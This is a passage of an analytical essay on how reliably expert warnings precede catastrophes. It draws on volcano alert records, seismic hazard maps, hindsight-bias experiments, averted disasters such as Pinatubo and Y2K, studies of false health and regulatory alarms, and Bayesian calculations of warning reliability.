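
Volcano observatories keep dated records of both eruptions and alerts, so researchers can start from a list of eruptions and check which ones had a warning.

Between 1990 and 2013, 60 volcanoes in 11 countries produced 194 eruptions for which the observatory had an alert scheme and a continuous record of its alerts. For 38 of them, just under 20%, the observatory raised its alert level in the 30 days before the eruption and kept it raised. In ten of these cases it raised the level step by step to a suitably high point, and in the other 28 it did not raise it far enough. For 76 eruptions the observatory raised the level only after the eruption had started, and for 75 it never raised it. In the remaining five cases it raised the level but lowered it too soon.

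Observatories give appropriate alerts more often before larger eruptions, probably because these come with longer and stronger unrest. Forty of the 194 eruptions scored at least 3 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, which runs from 0 to 8, and about 30% of those had an appropriate alert. Equipment makes an even bigger difference. The share was 14% at volcanoes with only one or two seismometers close by, and 43% at volcanoes with three or four and better measurements of gas and ground movement. The share also seems to depend on how many people live nearby. In one densely populated country, observatories gave appropriate alerts before 45% of eruptions at volcanoes with more than a million people within 30 kilometres, compared with about 21% at the others.

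The Alaskan record is similar. Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018), in *Alaska Volcano Observatory alert and forecasting timeliness*, examined 53 eruptions between 1989 and 2017 and counted a forecast as successful if the observatory issued a formal warning before the eruption began. Where a local seismic network was working, the observatory forecast six of ten large eruptions and one of eleven small ones. Without one, it forecast two of 32, which brings the total to nine of 53, or 17%. But it forecast all four of the large eruptions at monitored volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years. Some of the Alaskan eruptions are presumably also among the 194, so the two results are only partly independent.

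The share of eruptions preceded by a warning depends so heavily on equipment that it is closer to a measure of how many seismometers governments have installed, and where, than to a constant.

### Earthquakes

Nobody can reliably forecast the day of an earthquake, so the nearest thing to a warning is a hazard map. The Global Seismic Hazard Assessment Program finished one for the whole world in 1999. Wyss, Nekrasova and Kossobokov (2012) explain in *Errors in expected human losses due to incorrect seismic hazard estimates* that the mapmakers extrapolate from frequent small earthquakes to rare large ones. For each place, they calculate the strength of shaking that the ground has a 10% chance of exceeding within 50 years.

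In *Global Seismic Hazard Assessment Program maps are erroneous*, Kossobokov and Nekrasova checked the map against the 60 earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more since its publication. All 60 were "surprises", and half were "big surprises", in which the map implied light or moderate damage and the real damage was significant or total. In Eos' *Reality Check Seismic Hazard Models You Can Trust*, critics of the map report the same result for all 88 earthquakes of that size between 1990 and 2009, some of which predated the map. They also say that the map underestimated the 12 deadliest earthquakes of 2000 to 2011, which together killed more than 700,000 people. GC RAS, a geophysical centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences, reports that Kossobokov has since extended the criticism to the maps that the Global Earthquake Model foundation published in 2019 and 2023.

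The test behind the 60-out-of-60 result is harsher than it looks. A 10% chance in 50 years is about 2% in ten years, so even if the map were perfect, shaking would exceed its figure at about 2% of all places in any decade. We would expect to find that 2% among the places that had just had a huge earthquake. The critics looked only at those places, so they selected on the outcome, much as Clarke and Eddy did, though with the opposite result.

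Their criticism is still partly right. A good map should already allow for such an earthquake along a fault that produces one every century or two, so the map's figures should have been high enough in at least some of the 60 cases. They never were, which suggests that the map generally set them too low. But a figure that is too low can still count as a warning. If the map marked a place as dangerous but understated the shaking, it scores 2, because it gave the hazard and the place correctly. If it indicated light shaking and buildings collapsed, it counts as a reassurance.

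### Why 90% and 20% are so far apart

Small samples explain little of the difference between 18 of 20 and 38 of 194. The usual shortcut for a 95% interval gives 77% to 103% for 18 of 20, which is impossible, so it is better to use the formula of the statistician Edwin Wilson:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96.

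| Set of cases | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernov and colleagues' disasters | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70 to 97% |
| Eruptions in 11 countries | 38 of 194 | 20% | 15 to 26% |
| The larger of those eruptions | About 12 of 40 | 30% | 18 to 45% |
| Alaskan eruptions | 9 of 53 | 17% | 9 to 29% |
| Large Alaskan eruptions with a working network | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31 to 83% |

The intervals assume that each set is a random sample of independent cases. Many of the eruptions come from the same few volcanoes, so they are not quite independent and the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The 20 disasters are not a random sample. Even so, the first two intervals are much too far apart for chance to explain the gap.

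Selection explains part of the gap between the two figures, so they don't show that people foresee the failures of organizations far better than they foresee eruptions, though there may be some truth in that. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Turning a true share of 20% into an observed 90% would take an r of about 37, and it is hard to believe that the authors were 37 times as likely to pick a disaster with the failure as one without it.

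Most of the rest of the gap probably comes from what each count treats as a warning. An observatory's alert counts only if it was raised in the 30 days before the eruption, while an engineer's memo counts even if it is years old. If we apply the same standard to both, the gap more or less disappears. All 194 eruptions happened at volcanoes for which an observatory already had an alert scheme, so someone had identified the hazard and the place beforehand. That is a specificity of 2 by the standard we have used for memos, and it makes the warned share of the eruptions close to 100%.

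Only one or two of the eleven catastrophes at the start of this section meet the standard used for volcanoes, an official alert to the danger in the last 30 days. That is 9 to 18%, about the same as for the volcanoes. Katrina qualifies because of the Weather Service bulletin, and Fukushima might, since officials issued a tsunami warning after the earthquake. At NASA, the engineers' objection did not become an official alert, and the President's Daily Brief about bin Laden came 36 days before September 11.

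The events also differ in severity. The disasters in the books all did serious harm, whereas 154 of the 194 eruptions were small and many of the 194 threatened nobody, so an observatory that missed one did not necessarily leave anyone in danger. A fairer comparison would use only eruptions that killed more than 50 people, but there are too few of these for a useful count. None of this shows how many warnings come true. Finding that out would require sampling warnings instead of disasters, as Allan Mazur did with 31 warnings about health.

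### Recurrent hazards and new technologies

Volcanologists commonly distinguish long-range from short-range warnings. The National Academies' *Forecasting Eruptions* (2017) describes long-term forecasts, which geologists base on the deposits of past eruptions, and short-term ones, which rely mainly on instruments. Scientists had both at Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991. Old deposits had shown them how large an eruption might be, and the volcano then gave weeks of fairly orderly signals. Officials evacuated people up to 40 kilometres away before the climax, but about 800 people still died, mostly from mudflows and collapsing roofs. Pinatubo is the clearest example so far of a catastrophe that people predicted and acted on, but did not do enough about.

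In other disasters, the long-range warning existed but later steps failed. Geologists already knew that an eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia could send mudflows down its valleys. The volcano was restless for a year before it erupted in 1985, and scientists drew hazard maps, but government agencies gave no timely guidance and more than 25,000 people died. Mount Ontake in Japan had an extensive monitoring network, but nobody recognized any warning from it before an eruption killed 57 people in 2014. For a recurrent hazard, then, a long-range warning nearly always exists, but its existence is a poor guide to whether people will get out in time.

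Warnings about technology usually explain how a failure could happen but not when. Applegate could explain how a DC-10 would be lost, but not on which flight. Challenger was unusual because the danger depended on the weather at a scheduled launch, so the engineers could name the day. Volcanologists, by contrast, often know where an eruption will happen and sometimes when, but they still have difficulty predicting its size, style and duration, which the National Academies call major challenges.

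A recurrent hazard also has a known frequency, at least roughly. Layers of lake sediment record more than 100 small eruptions of Villarrica in Chile over the last 600 years, or about one every six years. Such a record can mislead, since Villarrica has also had an enormous eruption at some point in the last 10,000 years, but it gives a forecaster somewhere to start. With a new technology there may be nothing comparable. NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one before Challenger's last flight. If p is the chance of a loss on each flight, the highest value that this record leaves plausible at the 95% level is the solution of

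(1 − p)^24 = 0.05

which is about 12%. The flight record alone could not distinguish a fairly safe vehicle from one that would be lost on every ninth flight. Engineers had to judge the risk from burned rings and laboratory tests, and managers could dispute those more easily than a count of past losses.

The people who warn of earthquakes and floods also tend to differ from those who warn about technologies. Clarke says that a Cassandra usually runs the programme that collects the data. For an earthquake or a flood, that person is often a scientist outside the organization at risk, like Okamura or van Heerden, and other scientists can check the evidence. Warnings about a technology come more often from an employee or contractor, like Boisjoly or Applegate, who has information that outsiders lack. According to Chernov, the designers of the Chernobyl reactor hid known defects from Soviet leaders,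 and operators at one nuclear plant were not told about minor accidents at others.

The counts depend on which warnings become public. An insider's warning can be very precise, but the public may never see it unless an inquiry can demand the documents. Inquiries follow disasters, so most memos warning about products that never failed remain unpublished.

The division is not absolute. Molina and Rowland could warn about CFCs from outside the industry because the chemistry was public, and Rajan did not need to work at a bank to see how fund managers' pay affected their decisions. At TEPCO, the most precise warning came from the company's own calculation. Inside knowledge does not always help, since de Havilland's engineers trusted their own fatigue test of the Comet, which misled them.

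## Correcting for hindsight and for averted disasters

Even a list of catastrophes drawn at random would give a distorted picture of how people treat warnings. Whoever grades the documents knows how each case ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time. The list also leaves out the disasters that people prevented.

### What knowing the outcome does to a reader

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account came with four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence presenting one of the endings as fact. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four read a false one. All the students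 then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all of them students rated an ending as more likely if they believed it had happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this line at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, someone who knows about the September 11 attacks will notice the flight schools first when reading the FBI's files from the summer of 2001.

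The average increase of 10.8 points roughly doubled the odds students assigned to an ending. The effect on the odds was larger for endings that had seemed unlikely. Most catastrophes seem unlikely beforehand, so the bias may be worse for them, although the experiments tested no ending that started below about 6%.

Fischhoff then told 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. The average effect was still 9.2 points, and the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. When he asked another 94 students to guess the answers of people who had not known the ending, the average effect was 8.7 points. In a separate study, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities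 than they had. This is a good reason to count only warnings written down at the time, since even an honest witness may remember being more worried than he was.

Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found a fairly large effect in 2021, averaging 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Two later attempts failed. One, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12. Both failed studies also looked at symptoms of depression, so they may not be fully independent. Other researchers, using different methods, have found the bias in surgeons, nurses and voters. The bias is probably real, but its size seems to vary a lot between settings.

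Some of the shift is also justified, because an outcome is evidence about the risk that came before it. Suppose an engineer thinks a rocket is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of failing on each launch. If the next launch fails, she should be 91% sure that the risk was 10%. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, American courts have no consistent way of deciding when to use outcomes as evidence in this way. But a failed launch doesn't change what an earlier memo said, or what its readers could have known when they read it.

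### A precaution before and after the flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgements of whether somebody should have acted, the judgements that matter most for unheeded warnings. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour slide show about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris could catch under the bridge in winter and flood the land upstream. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. By the K / L rule, the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

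One group watched a planning meeting and had to decide whether to hire the operator. The others watched a trial with the same six witnesses. The city had not hired the operator, a barge and some ice had lodged under the bridge in its first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

| | Said the precaution was required | Share |
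|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 | 58% |
| After the flood, with an instruction about hindsight | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The judge also told the students in the last row that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently, but this made no difference.

The groups were small, so the real gap between foresight and hindsight could be from about 11 to 54 percentage points. Part of it may come from the setting, since people are more inclined to blame somebody at a trial than in a planning meeting. The participants were also students, but Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* cites a study in which professional judges made the same mistake. They were more likely to find negligence because they thought they would have foreseen the harm themselves.

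In the Duluth story, the city's disaster commission had even warned explicitly, in a memo, that ice or debris under the bridge could cause a flood, and had recommended that the city consider a winter operator. This warning scores at least 2 and is actionable. Three quarters of the people who heard the story without knowing the outcome decided that the city should not pay for one. If the flood had been real, an inquiry would have found the memo, and most readers would probably have said that the city ignored it.

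Hindsight should therefore distort the classes more than the specificity scores. Anyone can check whether a document names a mechanism, but deciding whether officials did "plainly less" than a warning called for, or whether a measure had a fair chance of working, is much closer to what the Stanford students had to judge. The eleven catastrophes counted so far were graded with their outcomes known, so the count probably includes too many unheeded warnings.

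### Grading with the outcome hidden

Asking graders to be careful isn't enough. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff writes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski report that some experimenters reduced it by making participants write down reasons other outcomes could have occurred, but that no known technique removed it completely.

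The better approach is to hide the outcome from the person judging the warnings. One person collects the documents, deletes anything that identifies the case, and mixes in warnings from the same office and period that were not followed by a disaster. A second person scores each document and decides whether its reader should have acted, given the cost of the proposed measure. They compare the warnings with what happened only after the scoring is done. This comparison cannot be blind, because whether a measure would have worked depends on how the disaster actually happened. In New Orleans, for example, it depended on how the canal walls failed.

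Graders will recognize the most famous cases even if the outcome is hidden, because anyone who reads a memo about O-rings and cold weather will know it is about Challenger. They can still read the document beside warnings of things that did not happen. The President's Daily Brief of 6 August 2001 looks damning by itself, but less so next to that spring's reports of plots in London, Boston and Yemen. If a grader cannot explain why an official should have acted on this warning and not on the others, it is hard to say the official failed to heed it, unless all of them called for action.

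### The disasters missing from the list

If people heed a warning and their response works, there is no catastrophe to count. The recorded catastrophes that followed a warning are therefore mostly those in which the warning failed. Suppose 100 hazards will each cause a catastrophe unless somebody prevents it. Experts warn of 50, and people avert 30 of those.

| | Warned of | Not warned of | Total |
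|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Averted | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Catastrophes | 20 | 50 | 70 |

Warnings preceded 20 of the 70 catastrophes, or 29%. People responded successfully to 60% of all the warnings, but those successes left nothing for an inquiry to investigate. Someone who studies only the catastrophes will therefore find 20 warnings, all of which failed, and may wrongly conclude that nobody listens to experts.

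More generally, if experts warn of a share w of all hazards and people avert a share s of the hazards they are warned of, then

P(W | C) = w(1 − s) / (1 − ws)

With w at 50% and s at 60%, this gives the 29% in the example. If people averted only 20% of the hazards they were warned of, the share of disasters that had been warned of would rise to 44%, even though experts would be no better at foreseeing hazards.

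So people could have heeded most warnings even if most catastrophes were preceded by one. Suppose that 90 out of 100 catastrophes had been warned of. If 60% of all warnings succeeded, there were 225 warnings, and people averted the other 135 disasters. If no warnings succeeded, there were only 90, but the list of catastrophes would be the same.

But the 29% does not need correcting for every purpose. It is the right figure for the proportion of catastrophes that had a warning, and the question about AI also assumes that a catastrophe happens. It understates how often experts saw a danger coming, which was 50% of the time. The share of past disasters that had a warning applies to a new kind of hazard only if people are about as good at spotting and responding to it as they were with the old ones.

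In 1994 Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote about normal accidents, remarked that accident investigations "examine only systems that failed", and not those with the same characteristics that have not failed (quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on the sociologist of that name). An inquiry that finds a memo warning of danger at a failed company has therefore not shown that the memo was unusual. To show that, investigators would have to search the files of similar companies that had no accident. If half of them had similar memos, such a memo would be weak evidence that a company was in danger. The search might also show that the other companies had acted on their warnings, as the owners of another Japanese nuclear site did when they protected it against tsunamis.

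To call something an averted disaster, we need evidence that the harm was coming and that the response to a warning prevented it. One of the two cases below is weaker on the first point, and the other is weaker on the second.

### The evacuation around Pinatubo

Nobody can argue that scientists exaggerated the danger at Pinatubo, as people often do when officials evacuate a town and nothing happens, because the volcano did erupt. The National Academies call the 1991 eruption the largest of the previous hundred years. The evacuation came before the climax, and the US Air Force also moved valuable property out of Clark Air Base in time. About 800 people died, a small fraction of the toll six years earlier at Nevado del Ruiz, where the eruption was much smaller.

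It is harder to estimate how many people would have died without the warning. The US Geological Survey estimates that the forecasts saved at least 5,000 lives, but its scientists helped make those forecasts, and any such figure depends on a guess about how many people would have stayed. Pinatubo produced steam explosions and then increasingly violent eruptions before the climax, so some residents would surely have fled without advice. Ruiz is also an imperfect comparison, because the mudflows there ran into a town. Still, many people in the evacuated area could not have known how far the climactic eruption would reach, whereas geologists could judge from old deposits, so the warning very probably saved thousands of lives.

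Pinatubo appears on lists of disasters because the response was incomplete. If the 800 people who died had survived, the eruption would have fallen below the 50-death threshold, unless the property damage alone qualified it. Partial successes like this often stay visible. Limits on CFCs, for example, came too late to prevent the ozone hole but kept the damage from growing much worse.

### The year 2000 repairs

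The main doubt about the year 2000 case is whether there would have been a disaster without the repairs. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so in January 2000 they might treat the date as 1900. A program that subtracted a birth year of 65 from 00 would get an age of minus 65. Programmers had described the fault years in advance and identified the systems at risk and the exact day, which is more detail than almost any other warning includes. Some people expected power grids, banks and telephone networks to fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January.

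The Y2K bug was real, and it caused errors in some programs that had not been repaired. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A few satellites and monitoring systems at nuclear plants also had trouble. Programmers had already corrected many more faults like these in banks and utilities, and it is unlikely that all of those would have been harmless.

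The best evidence that Y2K repairs didn't avert a large disaster comes from countries such as Italy and Russia, which started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain but also had few serious problems. If the repairs had prevented a collapse elsewhere, these countries should have suffered badly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since they depended less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. But it suggests that people could have fixed many of the faults after they appeared, at a lower cost.

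The year 2000 problem was therefore not strictly a false alarm, because the fault was real. The repairs probably prevented more than $1 billion of losses worldwide, which is enough to count as a catastrophe if all the failures form one connected event. There is much less reason to think that they prevented the general breakdown that some people had predicted. Even if they averted a catastrophe, they were worth their price only if they saved hundreds of billions of dollars.

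## Counting the warnings that proved false

Some harms that people warn of, unlike the year 2000 fault, turn out not to exist. To estimate warning reliability, P(C | W), a researcher has to start with a set of warnings and check whether each one came true. Few people have done this outside weather and economic forecasting. The best attempts are about health, where scientists often agree after a few decades on whether a warning was right.

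### Thirty-one health warnings, decades later

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur used 30 to 50 years of later research to judge 31 health warnings that had become public issues between 1948 and 1971. He took them from Edward Lawless's 1977 collection of public controversies over technology, and they covered such things as DDT, birth control pills, nuclear weapons tests and fluoride in drinking water. The journalist J.W. Anderson's review of the book in *Resources*, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. That makes 58% valid, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 41 to 74%.

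This is much better than the usual remark about prophets of doom suggests, but it isn't quite P(C | W), because Mazur counted a warning as true if the threat to health was real, however few people it harmed. One advantage of his approach is that it doesn't count an averted disaster as a false alarm if research confirmed the hazard.

All 31 warnings had also become public controversies, so a memo like Boisjoly's, which hardly anyone saw, could not have got into the collection. A reviewer for Choice, quoted by the book's publisher, noted that there was no comparable study of warnings that were "unheeded, unhyped, and later proved true". False warnings that nobody noticed are missing too, and they probably outnumber the true ones that nobody noticed, so I expect the reliability of all health warnings to be below 58%.

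Whether a warning proved false can depend on which harm it predicted. *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur 2001) relied on expert panels and well-designed studies rather than anecdotes. A US National Research Council committee concluded in 1993, after more than 50 studies, that there was no credible evidence that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer. But fluoride does mottle some people's teeth, and the research on hip fractures was inconsistent. A warning can also be reasonable at the time and still prove false. Mazur thought American health officials had been "reckless" to promote fluoridation as early as they did, given how little data they had.

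Mazur then looked for features, visible from the start, that separated true warnings from false ones. The clearest was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at an orthodox institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also true more often when the news was not already full of other health threats.

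Mazur found that neither the amount of publicity nor efforts by journalists or campaigners to increase it made a difference to whether a warning proved false. But with only 31 cases, he could have missed a fairly large effect. If half the warnings had been hyped, the shares of hyped and unhyped warnings that proved false would have had to differ by about 35 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

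Mazur's signs can also mislead. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about DDT in 1962, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist. Her readers still remembered a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true warning about the drug thalidomide. Her warning had neither sign, yet she was right about the harm to wildlife.

### First reports of drug reactions

Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient often publish a short report, and regulators have to decide how seriously to take it. *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (Venning, 1982) reviewed the first reports of new reactions that four leading medical journals had published in 1963. Five came from deliberate studies. The other 47 were anecdotes, often about a single patient, and 18 years later 35 of them (74%) were clearly correct.

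But 28 of the 47 had been convincing from the beginning. In some, for example, a patient had collapsed right after taking the drug or had fallen ill again when given it a second time. Researchers had confirmed only seven (37%) of the 19 reports that still needed verification in 1963. Some of the other 12 may also be true, since a very rare reaction might not produce another published case in 18 years. Venning's reports were 74% reliable if the 28 convincing ones are included, or 37% if they are left out.

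*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues, 2022) is more recent and covers far more warnings. It examined possible drug dangers that the US Food and Drug Administration had identified from reports of side effects. HealthDay (2022) gives the total as 603 between 2008 and 2019. The agency had resolved 68.5% of them by December 2021, and 78% of the resolved ones led to regulatory action. The 78% measures how often the agency acted rather than how often the warnings were correct, because a regulator can act on a false alarm.

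### Four needless regulations out of 88

Critics of regulation often say that governments act on groundless fears. Hansen and Tickner tested this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter written for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, searched the literature, and interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups. They then compared each claim with international reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization, or with national reviews and individual studies if no international review existed.

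To count as a "regulatory false positive", a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator must have taken measures against a suspected risk, such as a ban or a compulsory label. Later evidence must also have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
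| Real risk | 28 | Passive smoking and lung cancer |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered too few of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were the labelling of saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, the long refusal to approve more uses of food irradiation, a mass vaccination against swine flu, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 as a precaution against a crop disease that turned out to be much milder than it had been the year before.

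Four out of 88 is 5%, but this figure depends heavily on how the other categories are counted. The clearest example is the warning about the MMR vaccine. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link with autism. Large studies later found none, but in the meantime fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner don't count this warning as a false positive because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but anyone counting warnings would have to include it.

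| Treatment of the cases | False alarms | Cases counted | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88, as published | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Only real risks and false positives | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Alarms without regulation added as false | 15 | 43 | 35% |
| Undecided cases added, half of them false | 31 | 75 | 41% |
| Undecided cases added, all of them false | 47 | 75 | 63% |

The 35% is probably a little high, because one of the 11 unregulated alarms was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that seriously injured many women.

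In *Regulatory False Positives*, Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected that an earlier version of the review counted highly uncertain risks as real. Regulators often assume the worst plausible value for a danger as a precaution. Cox complained that the reviewers treated such values as true, took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real, and treated ambiguous statistical associations as causes. He argued that criteria like these can count a nonexistent risk as real, so the reviewers might have found few false positives even if there were many.

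Cox is right about some of the 28. One is the claim that homocysteine, a substance in the blood, hardens the arteries, but lowering it with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks in large trials. Acid rain is on the list because it damaged some high-altitude spruce forests, although the same federal assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected. But the warnings about passive smoking, radon and the ozone layer were well founded. If a quarter of the 28 were false alarms, the figure in the second row of the table would rise from 13% to 34%.

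The standard of proof was also uneven. It is very difficult to show with high confidence that something is harmless, so a harmless product can stay undecided for decades. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. They class the cranberry alarm of 1959 as undecided, for example, while Anderson's review of Mazur's book calls it false.

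Somebody had already picked out all 88 cases as false alarms, so the percentages in the table don't measure the reliability of warnings in general. A list chosen this way should contain more false alarms than a random one, so four confirmed cases is a poor result for the critics. But it does not establish Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with real dangers that governments neglected. To show that, they would need to draw both from the same set of warnings.

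Many needless precautions may also be impossible to identify. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of the European Environment Agency's first report on the subject, Maynard asked how anyone could tell that a precaution had been unnecessary. If a company drops a new drug after a worrying laboratory test, nobody learns whether it would have harmed patients. This is less of a problem when research continues after the regulator acts, as it did with saccharin.

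### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new strain of influenza, and one of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had caused the 1918 pandemic. Scientists knew that new strains tended to appear late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. Some also believed that epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968, or that virulent strains came back after 60 or 70 years. As far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

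The head of the CDC recommended making enough vaccine for everyone. In March President Gerald Ford met a group of leading experts, who unanimously supported the plan, and he asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

By the standards used so far, this warning would score 3 and count as actionable, which is better than most warnings before real catastrophes. It named the virus and the country, explained how the harm would come about, gave a rough size by comparison with earlier pandemics, and came with a measure the government could take. A specific warning is more useful than a vague one if it is true, but being specific does not make it more likely to be true.

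The decision was also easy to defend on cost. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. By the K / L rule, $135 million was worth spending if the chance of a similar pandemic was above 2 to 3.5%, assuming the vaccine prevented all the losses. If it prevented only a quarter of them, the chance had to be above about 8 to 14%.

By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by then, which implies 200 to 400 cases among them. The CDC suspended the programme, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the settlements and legal costs roughly doubled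 the federal government's bill of about $100 million.

One member of the CDC's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the CDC and a few colleagues thought the stored vaccine would take too long to distribute. They had reason to worry, because in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the large outbreaks began. Still, waiting would have let officials use new evidence. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, only four developed symptoms, all minor, and a study on monkeys also pointed to a mild disease.

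Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight, vaccinating everyone was not obviously a mistake. This seems right about making the vaccine, but less convincing about giving it to 40 million people before anyone had found a second outbreak.

### How little a warning can add

Suppose 10 of 100 hazards will end in catastrophe. Experts warn of nine of those 10 and 60 of the other 90.

| | Warned of | Not warned of | Total |
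|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No catastrophe | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The warned share is 9 out of 10, or 90%. An inquiry into almost any of these catastrophes would find that an expert had predicted it. But only nine of the 69 warnings came true, so their reliability is

P(C | W) = (0.9 × 0.1) / 0.69 = 13%

Before hearing any warning, someone would have put each hazard's chance of catastrophe at 10%. The warning raises it to 13%. Officials who dismissed every warning would be right 87% of the time, but they would still have ignored an expert's warning before nine out of 10 catastrophes.

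Bayes' rule is easier to use here if we write it with odds:

odds after a warning = odds before × P(W | C) / P(W | no C)

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how much a warning should change anyone's mind. In the example it is 0.9 / 0.667, or 1.35, so the odds go from 1 to 9 to about 1.35 to 9. A ratio of 1 would mean that experts warned of harmless hazards as often as dangerous ones, so their warnings would carry no information.

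In this example, the absence of a warning is more informative than a warning. Only one of the 31 hazards without a warning, about 3%, ends in catastrophe. A precaution that costs 5% of the possible loss is worth taking if there is a warning or if we don't know whether there is one, but not if a thorough search finds none. A precaution that costs 20% of the loss is not worth taking with or without a warning.

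The numbers in the example are invented, and real warnings can be much better. Economists' consensus forecasts predicted very few recessions by April of the year before, but the recession calls made that early had a likelihood ratio between 4 and 5. We cannot calculate the ratio for Mazur's health warnings because nobody knows how many technologies of the period were dangerous or how many harmless ones caused no public alarm.

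### Making a warning more informative

The simplest way to make warnings more reliable is to issue fewer false alarms. If the experts in the example caught the tenth catastrophe as well, reliability would rise only from 13% to 14%. If they still caught nine but cut their false alarms from 60 to 10, it would rise to 47%. Forecasters of natural hazards cannot always do this. Volcano observatories, for example, sometimes have to raise an alert for an eruption that never comes.

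When judging a warning, it helps to ask whether the warner would have said the same thing if there were no danger. Venning's criteria for drug reports are good because a false report would seldom meet them. If a patient recovers after stopping a drug and falls ill again after taking it again, coincidence is a poor explanation. He also gave weight to reports with a known pharmacological explanation, and to several cases of a very rare event. By contrast, Mazur called the arguments against fluoridation and against nuclear tests "virtually interchangeable". Campaigners on both issues objected to exposing whole populations to low doses of something known to be dangerous at high doses. This argument can be sound, since fallout does cause some cancers, but people could make it equally well about something harmless at low doses.

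Several warnings are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Five independent warnings with a likelihood ratio of 1.35 each would raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to about 33%. If four of the five only repeat the other, the chance rises to 13%, the same as after one warning. This may partly explain why warnings in Mazur's study were less reliable when other alarms were already in the news.

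Warners can also say how likely and how large the harm is. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, recommends that every warning state its uncertainty. CHDS's *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings* summarizes a related complaint by Lisa Robinson, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser, that product labels use much the same language for large risks ("wolves") and small ones ("puppies"). Small risks are far more common, so people soon learn to ignore the labels. If an expert attaches a probability and a deadline to each warning and keeps a public list of them all, other people can work out how often she is right.

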